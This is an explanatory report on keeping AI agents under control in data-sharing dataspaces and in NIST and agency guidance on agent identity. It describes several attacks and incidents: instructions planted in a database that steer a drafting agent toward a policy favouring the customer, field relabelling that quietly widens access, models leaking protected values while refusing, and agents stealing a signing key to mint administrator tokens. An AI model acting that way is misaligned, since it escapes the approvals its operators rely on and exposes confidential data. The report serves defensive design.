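A dataspace is an arrangement in which organisations share data under common rules and machine-readable agreements. The *IDSA Rulebook* (Steinbuss, 2026) sets out requirements for dataspaces on behalf of the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), whose members come from industry and research. Data passes directly from one organisation to another. Each runs a connector, a program that publishes offers, negotiates agreements and starts or stops transfers.

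Dataspaces commonly use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) for their policies. An ODRL policy contains permissions, prohibitions and duties, such as a duty to delete the data after thirty days. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* gives a formal method for checking, before any exchange, whether a customer's request conflicts with the provider's policy.

Lee and Lee, who work at Korea Trade Network in Seoul, use the example of a certificate of origin, which states where exported goods come from. They sort its fields into three classes:

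| Class | Fields |
|---|---|
| F0, public trade facts | Product code, country of origin, issue date, certificate number |
| F1, commercial quantities | Quantity, gross weight, declared value |
| F2, identities | Exporter, producer, and consignee (the party receiving the goods) |

Suppose an exporter agrees that a customer's agent may read the F0 and F1 fields for customs clearance. The agreement also requires removing the F2 fields before the data reaches the agent. Any sub-agents that the customer's agent starts may read only the F0 fields.

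An ordinary connector decides whether a transfer happens but doesn't alter what is in it. The exporter relies on the customer to perform the duties because the customer signed a contract and the exporter can sue. The exporter has less reason to rely on an agent, since nobody can sue an agent and it may pass work to others unknown to the exporter. Lee and Lee therefore put a gateway between the agent and the data to remove the F2 fields from each response.

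The gateway removed every protected value in 105 test cases where the values were in named fields. With only a written instruction to the model, all 105 responses still contained protected values. This was inevitable because an instruction doesn't change the data a model receives. An operator also can't rely on the model to withhold protected values it has received. In 27 of the 52 leaks found in a separate study of what models disclosed, the model quoted the protected value while refusing the request.

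The gateway failed in all seven measurable cases where the protected value was outside a named field, for instance in a free-text remark. Real trade documents contain many such remarks, so the perfect score on named fields is weak evidence of how much a whole document would reveal. The gateway also relies on the provider's labels, removing whatever is labelled F2 whether or not the label is right.

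### Drafting and publishing

*From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (Mustafa, Nadgeri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns plain-language instructions, such as one about displaying a museum's painting, into ODRL policies. *AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) divides this work among several agents and tests them on 770 cases. Both papers measure the quality of the drafts.

Lee and Lee found no step in these two systems, or in two related ones, where a person or a rule decides whether a draft may take effect. Research on drafting does not need such a step, but a company that linked one of these systems directly to its connector would have nobody approving its policies. Outside dataspaces, they found a partial exception in ActGov, where administrators confirm policies that a model proposes, although its fully automated version omits this confirmation.

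A draft has no effect until someone publishes it, after which the connector enforces it. Lee and Lee hold that an agent may draft a policy but must never perform the act that makes it binding. They define the "author" as whoever performs that act, even if an agent wrote every word.

In their example, the exporter's agent drafts a policy that restricts the customer's agent. They argue that the customer may be able to influence the exporter's agent, and so the rules that bind its own agent. To draft a policy, the exporter's agent reads the exporter's database, including column names and sample values. If the customer has planted an instruction there, the agent may write a policy that favours the customer. This seems plausible in trade, where a customer's order reference or delivery note can easily end up in a supplier's records. A company that both provides and uses data might also run the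 same agent in both roles.

IDSA also wants a human to approve the final agreement after agents negotiate prices and usage terms (Turkmayali, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments*). In a pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent reached terms in around 80 seconds, and about 95% of negotiations ended in agreement. The companies still had to conclude any binding contract themselves.

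IDSA is less specific about the definitions that a policy relies on. Its *AI and Dataspaces* recommends using AI to evaluate policies and to map one organisation's data descriptions onto another's. Lee and Lee point out that it doesn't name anyone to authorise a mapping that an agent produces. In Lee and Lee's design, the agent that drafts a mapping also proposes each field's class, so an approver who ignores the mapping may overlook a change in access.

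### Closing the route to publication

An agent can change a published policy by publishing the change itself (the authorisation route) or by writing a draft that a person then publishes (the influence route). Lee and Lee block the authorisation route by denying the agent access to the publishing service. That service accepts a draft only with a bound approval from a separate approval service, which no agent can contact.

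Their Proposition 1 states what this achieves. It rests on four conditions:

1. Publishing is not among the actions available to the agent.
2. The publishing service requires an approval issued by the approval service.
3. No sequence of the agent's actions can produce such an approval.
4. Every agreement contains the policy that the provider has stored at the moment of agreement.

If all four hold, the agent cannot on its own change the published policies or the registry of terms and labels they use. Every right the agent holds was in the published policy when the agent received that right.

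The fourth condition is necessary because the customer's agent takes part in negotiations. If the provider's connector accepted the customer's wording, the agent could widen its access by asking for a broader agreement, without touching the publishing service.

The proof is short because publishing is the only operation that changes the stored policies, and the agent can neither publish nor obtain the approval that publishing requires. Since the agent cannot change rights, there is no sequence of changes to predict, and the proof avoids the problem that Harrison and colleagues showed to be undecidable.

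No experiment tested the first three conditions, which describe how the system must be built. Lee and Lee tested the fourth in 12 negotiations using Eclipse Dataspace Components, an open-source connector. In four, the customer requested broader permissions than the provider had offered. The provider's connector accepted each request but sent back an agreement containing the published policy. The customer's connector rejected that agreement because it didn't match the request. All three negotiations that ended in an agreement used the provider's stored policy.

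The tests also showed that the stored offer can differ from the one the customer saw. After the provider widened an offer, a customer who quoted the old version received the wider one. A provider that widens an offer by mistake could therefore give a customer more access than they asked for.

Proposition 1 also assumes that the connector and the approval service are secure. The agents in the Hugging Face incident stole a signing key and made their own administrator tokens. Lee and Lee acknowledge that a stolen connector key would defeat their checks on sub-agents in the same way.

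### When a person approves a bad draft

The agent would be useless if the influence route were closed. Lee and Lee think Proposition 1 covers the "smaller half" of the problem. For the other half, they try to make it harder for a bad draft to get through.

Reviewers see each draft as a set of differences from the current policy. A program that contains no AI model flags changes that could widen someone's rights. It checks for a new permission, a looser condition, a weaker prohibition or duty, a newly named party, or a higher limit on sub-agents. It also flags any change it can't classify as widening or narrowing access. Two people must approve a flagged draft, and unflagged drafts go through ordinary human review. The first policy for any dataset counts as flagged because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

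The program also rejects drafts that contain actual data values, because a draft could otherwise carry the exporter's confidential records out of the company. It caught a sensitive value copied word for word in all five places tested. When hyphens replaced the spaces, the value got through in two of the five.

Some text looks different on screen from what software reads, so even a careful reviewer with a bound approval may approve words that the connector will interpret differently.

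### Relabelling a field

A policy's effect can change even when its text doesn't. Suppose the drafting agent proposes moving "consignee" from F2, the confidential class for identities, to F0, the public class. A reviewer might take this for a routine correction.

| | Consignee labelled F2 | Consignee labelled F0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for sub-agents | May read F0 fields | May read F0 fields |
| Duty | Remove F2 fields | Remove F2 fields |
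| Fields the gateway removes | Exporter, consignee, producer | Exporter, producer |
| A sub-agent asks for the consignee | Refused | Permitted |

The policy, shown in the first two rows, is the same in both columns, but the exporter now reveals who buys its goods. The gateway still performs its duty, and nothing records that the duty now covers fewer fields, so a log of completed duties would look normal.

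Relabelling a field can also alter agreements that companies have already signed, because agreements refer to classes such as F2 instead of listing each field. A later edit to the policy text in an offer should affect only later agreements, since each agreement contains the policy stored when the parties made it. Lee and Lee would have the system list every agreement affected by a relabelling, so that someone can review those agreements again.

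Lee and Lee also want a central registry to hold the labels, and two people to approve any change to a label, including one that tightens protection. Older security systems that label documents "secret" or "unclassified" similarly treat changing a label as a security decision. Lee and Lee have not built the registry. In their prototype, a local file determines which fields belong to each class, so anyone who can edit that file can change what the gateway removes.

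Besides label definitions, an ODRL policy may depend on a separate file that links its short terms to their full meanings, and editing that file could change the policy too. The proposed registry would also hold these files, but Lee and Lee did not test edits to them.

### Ninety edits

To find out which edits the flagging program would catch, Lee and Lee started from the certificate agreement and added a ban on reading the declared value. They then made 90 separate edits, of which 84 changed the policy's text and six changed only a label. For each edit they compared the system's answers before and after on every request in a fixed set. The set covered seven requesters, eight purposes (including none) and eight actions. Two of the actions always disclose the same information, while the other six can each be combined with 1,025 selections of fields:

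7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512 requests

Of the 90 edits, 75 changed what the policy permitted or weakened a duty. All six relabellings did both. Moving an F2 field to F0 allowed 80 requests that the system had refused, 64 for the customer's main agent and 16 for a sub-agent. Moving it to F1 allowed 64, all for the main agent.

Lee and Lee tried the flagging rules with and without a check on labels. They also tried a narrow reading of the rules, in which "removes a prohibition" meant deleting it outright, and a wide reading, in which the phrase covered any weakening.

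| What the program checked | Relabellings missed, of 6 | Effective text edits missed, of 69 | Harmless text edits flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text, narrow reading | 6 | 33 | 2 |
| Policy text, wide reading | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Text and labels, narrow reading | 0 | 33 | 2 |
| Text and labels, wide reading | 0 | 0 | 15 |

All six relabellings made a real difference to access, but none changed the policy's text. A program that reads only the text was therefore certain to miss them, and a company that compares old and new policy files line by line would miss them too.

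The 33 missed text edits are arguably more worrying, because the program had access to the changes. In 18 of them, the ban on reading the declared value remained but covered fewer requesters, purposes, actions or fields. Ten others narrowed a duty or switched it off without deleting it. Four named an outside organisation as a party to the policy. The narrow rule missed these because it mentioned only agents. The last one let sub-agents read more classes of data.

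Lee and Lee adopted the wide reading, which is the safer choice. However, it sends every harmless edit in the test to two reviewers. The test included no ordinary business edits, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

The experiment shows that these attacks can work, but it doesn't measure how often agents would attempt them. Lee and Lee constructed the edits for the experiment and applied them one at a time to a single agreement. They used their own model of the rules to answer the requests, because the real connector rejected the policy terms they needed. One of them wrote the edits, the model and the flagging program, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three. The later figures are more credible because Lee and Lee settled the design before generating the edits and disclosed that an earlier version of the test had ignored prohibitions altogether.

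The test had no human reviewers, so it measures whether an edit is sent for stricter review, not whether a reviewer would catch it. A tired reviewer might approve "consignee: F2 to F0" in seconds. Lee and Lee note that the best-known attempt to measure whether reviewers catch malicious changes, a study of open-source software, used people who hadn't consented, and the researchers withdrew it. A new study would need willing participants. It could also test whether reviewers do better when they see an edit's effect as well as the changed label, for example that sub-agents will be able to read the consignee's name.

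### How many reviewers a dataspace needs

Two-person review works only if there are enough people. Lee and Lee limit how many flagged drafts each approver may handle in a period, so that an overload shows up as a growing queue and not as hurried approvals. A central team can keep up as long as

*N*λ[π + (1 − π)*e*] ≤ *KC*

*N* is the number of participating organisations, and λ is the average number of drafts each submits per period. π is the share of drafts that are first publications, which always need the stricter review. The program flags a share *e* of the remaining drafts. On the right, *K* is the number of approvers and *C* is the number of reviews each can do in a period.

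Take 500 organisations that each submit a draft every five periods on average, so λ = 0.2. If 5% of drafts are first publications and the program flags 71.05% of the rest, the number of reviews needed per period is

500 × 0.2 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7105] ≈ 72

Three approvers who can each do 20 reviews per period can handle 60, so the queue grows by about 12 drafts every period. The same team could keep up with about 413 organisations, or the dataspace could hire a fourth approver. If the program checked only the policy's text, it would flag 36.8% of the later drafts, and about 40 reviews would arrive each period. In this example, the additional checks on labels and other definitions overload the team.

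The formula counts one review per draft. If a flagged draft counts toward the limits of both its approvers, the example needs about 145 reviews, and even seven approvers would fall slightly short.

The 71.05% figure could also be far too high for an ordinary dataspace, because it comes from an earlier collection of 380 drafts, 290 of which were attacks. Lee and Lee estimate that if 90% of drafts were harmless and a tenth of those changed a label, the program would flag 17.3%. With that share in the formula, the example needs only about 21 reviews per period. But the harmless drafts in the collection included no legitimate requests for wider access, which would also need review. These percentages are also based on the narrow reading of the rules. An operator would need to measure its own drafts before deciding how many approvers to hire.

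In Lee and Lee's simulation, a central team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 organisations, depending on the draft rate. One organisation could also block the queue by submitting many harmless drafts that the program flags. With a limit on each organisation's submissions, the simulated reviewers completed 7,116 drafts from other organisations, up from 3,340 without it.

### What local approval can take over

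An organisation can approve its own drafts instead of sending them to a central team. It knows its own data best, and its confidential samples can stay in-house. Central reviewers then handle only changes to labels, the shared vocabulary and the flagging program, because a change to any of these can affect many agreements at once.

If μ is the share of all drafts that need a central decision, the central team can support

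*N* = *KC* / (λμ)

organisations. In the earlier collection of drafts, μ was about 0.34. With the figures from the example, about 34 drafts per period would go to the central team, well within its capacity of 60. If each organisation submitted drafts three times as often, however, the three approvers could support only 292 organisations. At that faster rate, they could support 5,000 if central decisions made up 2% of drafts. Nobody has measured the share in a working dataspace, so it isn't clear how much local approval would help.

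Local queues never built up in Lee and Lee's simulation, but that doesn't show that local reviews would be good. Their setting includes thousands of small exporters, and at some of them the employee who runs the drafting agent may be the only person available to approve its work. A dataspace could let such firms use an outside reviewer, but they would have to show that reviewer some of their data.

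### Withdrawing an agreement

A provider that discovers a bad agreement wants to stop access at once. How quickly access stops depends on when the system checks whether the agreement is still valid.

Turkmayali describes a credential that identifies the agent, its model, its tools and the organisation legally responsible for it, which the connector verifies before a transaction begins. Lee and Lee instead check the agreement at every action. They compared this with storing the result of a check for a few seconds, and measured how long an agent kept its access after revocation:

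| When the system checks | Time until first refusal | Actions permitted after revocation | Delay added to a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every action | 34 milliseconds | 0 | About 1 second |
| Stored result, valid for 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | 99 | About 2 milliseconds |
| At every action, without consulting the revocation register | No refusal within 30 seconds | 439 in 30 seconds | Not measured |

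As the last row shows, the tested connector records a revocation in a separate register and leaves the agreement unchanged. Software that checks only the agreement can therefore keep granting access after the provider has withdrawn it.

Lee and Lee accept that an extra second may be too much for some long tasks. That delay seems small for an agent that handles confidential documents, and it is far shorter than a single model review typically took in L3M. A five-second delay might be acceptable for public trade statistics. Steinbuss similarly recommends a check at each use for highly sensitive data and allows periodic checks for less sensitive data. A stored result also keeps an agent working during a short outage, but then nobody can stop the agent until the result expires.

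Revoking the agreement stops the customer's main agent and all its sub-agents. To stop only one sub-agent, the two companies would have to amend their contract, which is inconvenient if one of twenty misbehaves. Still, cutting off all of them is probably the right first response when nobody yet knows what happened. Revocation can't recover data that the customer has already received.

### The five questions applied to data-sharing agreements

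Publishing a better version of a bad policy protects future agreements, but those made under the old version presumably keep its terms until the provider revokes or renegotiates them. Correcting a wrong label should affect existing agreements as soon as the correction takes effect, but under Lee and Lee's rules two people must approve that correction too, and it may have to wait in the queue. A provider that needs to act quickly should revoke the affected agreements before correcting the label.

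| | Edit to a policy's text | Relabelled field | Negotiated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The provider's drafting agent | The provider's drafting agent | The customer's agent, through its connector |
| Who approves? | One or more people; two if the program flags the edit | Two people, by a central decision | The provider's connector, under the published policy; IDSA's proposal adds a person |
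| Who carries it out? | The publishing service | The central registry, which nobody has built yet | The two connectors |
| What is the record? | The approver's name and a digest of the approved draft | The same, and a list of affected agreements | A copy of the agreement on each side |
| How can it be undone? | Publishing a corrected policy and revoking agreements made under the old one | Restoring the label, after another review | Revoking the agreement |

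## Official guidance: what NIST and other bodies ask for

Lee and Lee made their own rule that two people must approve certain changes. Official bodies offer plenty of advice on how agents should prove their identity and how little access they should have, but much less on who may change that access. Much of this advice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many companies also follow the security standards that NIST writes for federal agencies.

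### The February 2026 concept paper

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The project would show how to apply existing identity standards to agents and produce a practice guide with implementation details. The concept paper is a draft for consultation and is not binding.

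The project would cover agents inside an organisation and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. Booth and colleagues suggest three settings: helping staff with everyday work, analysing security information, and developing and deploying software. The security setting includes agents that take or recommend security actions, much as Microsoft's agent proposes sign-in policies.

Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf. They also ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's so that a human approval can be traced, and whether policies can change automatically when an agent gains new tools.

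NIST and the other bodies don't specify who should have the power to write credentials or change trust entries. An organisation could have a thorough procedure for issuing and cancelling keys and still let an agent's own account carry it out.

This omission matters because of two standards they are considering. Companies use the first, SCIM, to create, update and remove accounts across many systems, for example to open a new employee's accounts automatically. An agent with the right to send SCIM requests could open accounts for other agents. The second, Next Generation Access Control, supports policy changes triggered by events, so whoever writes a trigger in effect approves every change it later makes.

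### What NIST has published since

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on those responses, criticises five common practices: sharing a person's credentials with an agent, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST also warns that an agent may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

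NIST compares frequent requests for a user's permission to an attack in which someone sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. One possible remedy is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves in advance. A plan reduces the number of prompts but is usually broader than a bound approval, so the user has to think about everything it would permit. NIST also points out that an agent can ask for a password when it requests human input. A user who supplies it gives the agent a credential without any administrator issuing one.

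In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The same month, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and deployment, as FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the project on 27 October. Booth wrote it with two colleagues from NIST and one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

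The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. If an agent follows a planted instruction to seek payroll records, its permissions should stay the same. This works only if the agent can't edit the policy, which is why Jing kept the policy file out of the agent's reach. Biometric Update's summary doesn't name anyone who may edit the policy.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The demonstrations are supposed to help close the gap, and the practice guide will follow. Galluzzo still called the project "planned" in the description of his talk on 10 November.

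### Existing controls on who may make changes

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, already includes rules about administrative rights. US federal agencies must start from one of three sets of controls, called baselines, depending on whether a failure of the system would have a low, moderate or high impact. Other organisations can use the catalogue voluntarily. Some controls have numbered additions, shown in brackets below.

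| Control | Plain meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Decide which duties different people must perform, and set access rights to match | The person who requests a key for an agent can't also approve it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give users and programs only the access their tasks need | An agent that updates a website can't read payroll |
| AC-6(10), a limit on ordinary users | Prevent ordinary users from performing privileged functions | The agent's everyday account can't create keys |
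| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Require two people's approval for chosen commands or actions | Two people approve a new administrator token |
| CM-3, change control | Review, approve and record changes to chosen settings | Someone reviews an edit to the agent's permission rules |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Decide and enforce who may change the system | Only an administrator can write to the rules file |
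| IA-5, authenticator management | Check who receives a credential, protect it, and replace or revoke it when necessary | An administrator confirms which program will receive a key |
| SC-17, public key certificates | Allow only approved authorities in certificate stores | An agent can't add a root certificate to stop a browser warning |

Together these controls cover most of what an operator needs, but many leave details for the organisation to define. The organisation decides which duties to separate under AC-5, which commands need two people under AC-3(2), and which changes need review under CM-3.

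Suppose an agent at a federal benefits office needs a key for an address-checking service, and the office's system has a moderate impact rating. AC-6(10) stops the agent's ordinary account from creating the key, and IA-5 requires the office to verify which program receives it. The employee who runs the agent may still be able to request the key, approve it and issue it, unless the office has listed those duties as ones to separate. The office would also have to add any requirement that a second person approve the key, because none of the three baselines includes dual authorization.

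NIST's explanation of AC-3(2) refers to two authorised individuals, so an agent presumably can't be one of them. It would help if NIST said so explicitly, because some operators already use one model to approve another's actions.

An overlay could settle these matters. It adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls and filling in some of the blanks. NIST proposed overlays for AI systems in August 2025, with separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. By March 2026 NIST had published none for agents, according to a guide for company boards by Attribit. The existing controls still apply to federal systems that include agents, but each agency has to work out how. A useful overlay would list creating a key, adding an allow rule and deleting a deny rule among the actions that need a second person.

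### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is more direct than NIST's concept paper. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

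The six agencies advise operators to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and also to prohibit "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A safer reading of the second prohibition is that an agent may pass on authority only with approval, an end date and a record. Read literally, it might permit unapproved delegation that has an end date and a record. The ban on modifying privileges covers only an agent's *own*, so two agents that can each change the other's privileges could get around it.

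The agencies recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent's identity to its authorised roles. They say systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. A similar check of accounts might have exposed the administrator accounts that agents created at OpenAI, provided the agents couldn't also edit the registry. The registry is a trust store, but the agencies don't specify who may add an entry.

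The agencies are clearer about approval. They say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. They suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents is a weak safeguard if they all run on the same model and share its flaws. A new credential should count as high stakes even when the task that needs it is minor, because the credential can outlast the task.

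One of the agencies' examples shows how access can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity.

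To make such cases easier to detect, the agencies recommend logging every change to identities and privileges and denying agents write access to the logs. A person should review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return to one that worked.

Their broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Issuing keys and editing access policy hardly qualify, so an operator who followed this advice would keep agents away from most administrative work. Many companies, including customers of Microsoft's sign-in policy agent, already use agents for more than this advice allows.

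To help readers anticipate attacks, the agencies refer them to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. Its 2026 list for agent applications includes the abuse of identities and privileges. The agencies caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

### The OpenID Foundation's paper

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) four months before NIST's concept paper. South and his co-authors recommend that tools leave access decisions to a central authorization server. A company's IT staff could then manage agents' permissions in one place, and employees wouldn't have to approve each tool separately.

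South calls dynamic registration, a kind of credential write in which clients register themselves, a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The Model Context Protocol has since deprecated dynamic registration.

South also describes problems that central control doesn't solve. An agent may start sub-agents, and there is no clear mechanism for narrowing their authority at each step. When several people with different permissions share one agent, no widely used protocol keeps those permissions apart. Agents that operate a screen can bypass controls built into programming interfaces. If an administrator is logged in to a management console, such an agent may be able to press "create key", whatever limits the company has placed on its tokens.

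### Requirements, recommendations and silence

The answers to three questions differ in force as well as content:

| Source | Who may write agent credentials? | Who may change trust entries? | Who approves a change of policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, for US federal agencies | Requirement to manage credentials; the agency chooses who does it | Requirement to admit only approved certificate authorities, above low impact; the agency chooses who approves them | Requirement to review changes the agency has chosen to control, above low impact; the agency chooses the reviewer |
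| NIST's concept paper | Silence; it asks how to issue, update and revoke keys | Silence | Silence; it asks whether policies can change automatically |
| NIST's ten principles, as Biometric Update summarises them | Silence | Silence | Recommendation to separate permissions from the agent's decisions; no approver named |
| The six agencies' guidance | Recommendation that agents not change their own privileges; silence on who may issue credentials | Recommendation to keep a registry; silence on who may edit it | Recommendation that designers or operators decide when a person must approve; silence on other changes |
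| The OpenID Foundation's paper | Recommendation to use a central server, and a warning against dynamic registration | Recommendation of central management by IT staff in companies; no separate rule for trust entries | Recommendation of central policy; no separate approver named |

The only requirements come from the catalogue that NIST wrote before AI agents were common, and they bind only federal agencies. An agency that hasn't chosen to separate the three powers can comply even if one administrator holds them all.

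### Existing standards or new ones?

NIST argues for adapting existing standards because most early failures are familiar. Companies have been sharing passwords and leaving permanent keys in files for decades, and short-lived tokens with narrow permissions already exist. The incidents of 2026 largely support this argument. PocketOS and METR each lost control of a credential that gave more access, or lasted longer, than the work required, and neither needed a new standard to prevent it.

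Some respondents think the existing standards don't go far enough. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) accepts OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM as a foundation but argues that they don't fully handle permissions that travel between organisations, chains of delegation, or offline checks. It proposes that agents carry signed digital credentials stating what they may do. For example, without contacting a customer's systems, a supplier could verify that the customer's agent may place orders of up to 1,000 euros.

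1Password, which also responded to NIST, argues that an agent's ability to reason makes it different from older automated programs. A fixed policy for a nightly backup can work for years, but the same approach may fail with an agent that finds a new way to do its job each week. In an informal comment under NIST's August post, a reader from the company Hushmesh went further, arguing that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those in its staff and key management. The reader also argued that agents working across organisations need a new foundation that makes those dependencies verifiable.

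The OpenID Foundation's position is between these views. South finds that OAuth works well within one organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work alone for long periods. In a separate submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that the identity infrastructure agents rely on is still maturing.

The argument for new standards is therefore strongest for agents that deal with other companies, which the NCCoE project mostly leaves out at first. SpruceID, 1Password and Hushmesh also have products or designs to promote, but SpruceID proposes a fair test, in which the NCCoE would compare OAuth with signed credentials for security, scalability and the work needed to run them. Until someone carries out such a test, an operator with agents inside one company has little reason to wait for a new standard.

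A new kind of credential would still need an issuer, and SpruceID addresses this more fully than NIST's concept paper does. SpruceID proposes that the organisation that owns an agent should manage the agent's keys centrally, with human oversight, and that every permission should derive from one held by a person or organisation. According to Kotz, two industry coalitions say the limits on delegated authority should be open to audit.

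SpruceID proposes that when an agent needs more access, it should send a request that a reviewer can understand without seeing the rest of the task. The reviewer may be a person, or another agent that a person has authorised to approve such requests. Because the second option would let one agent expand another's permissions, an operator who uses it should allow the reviewing agent to grant only permissions from a short list that a person has fixed in advance, and have all other requests sent to a person.
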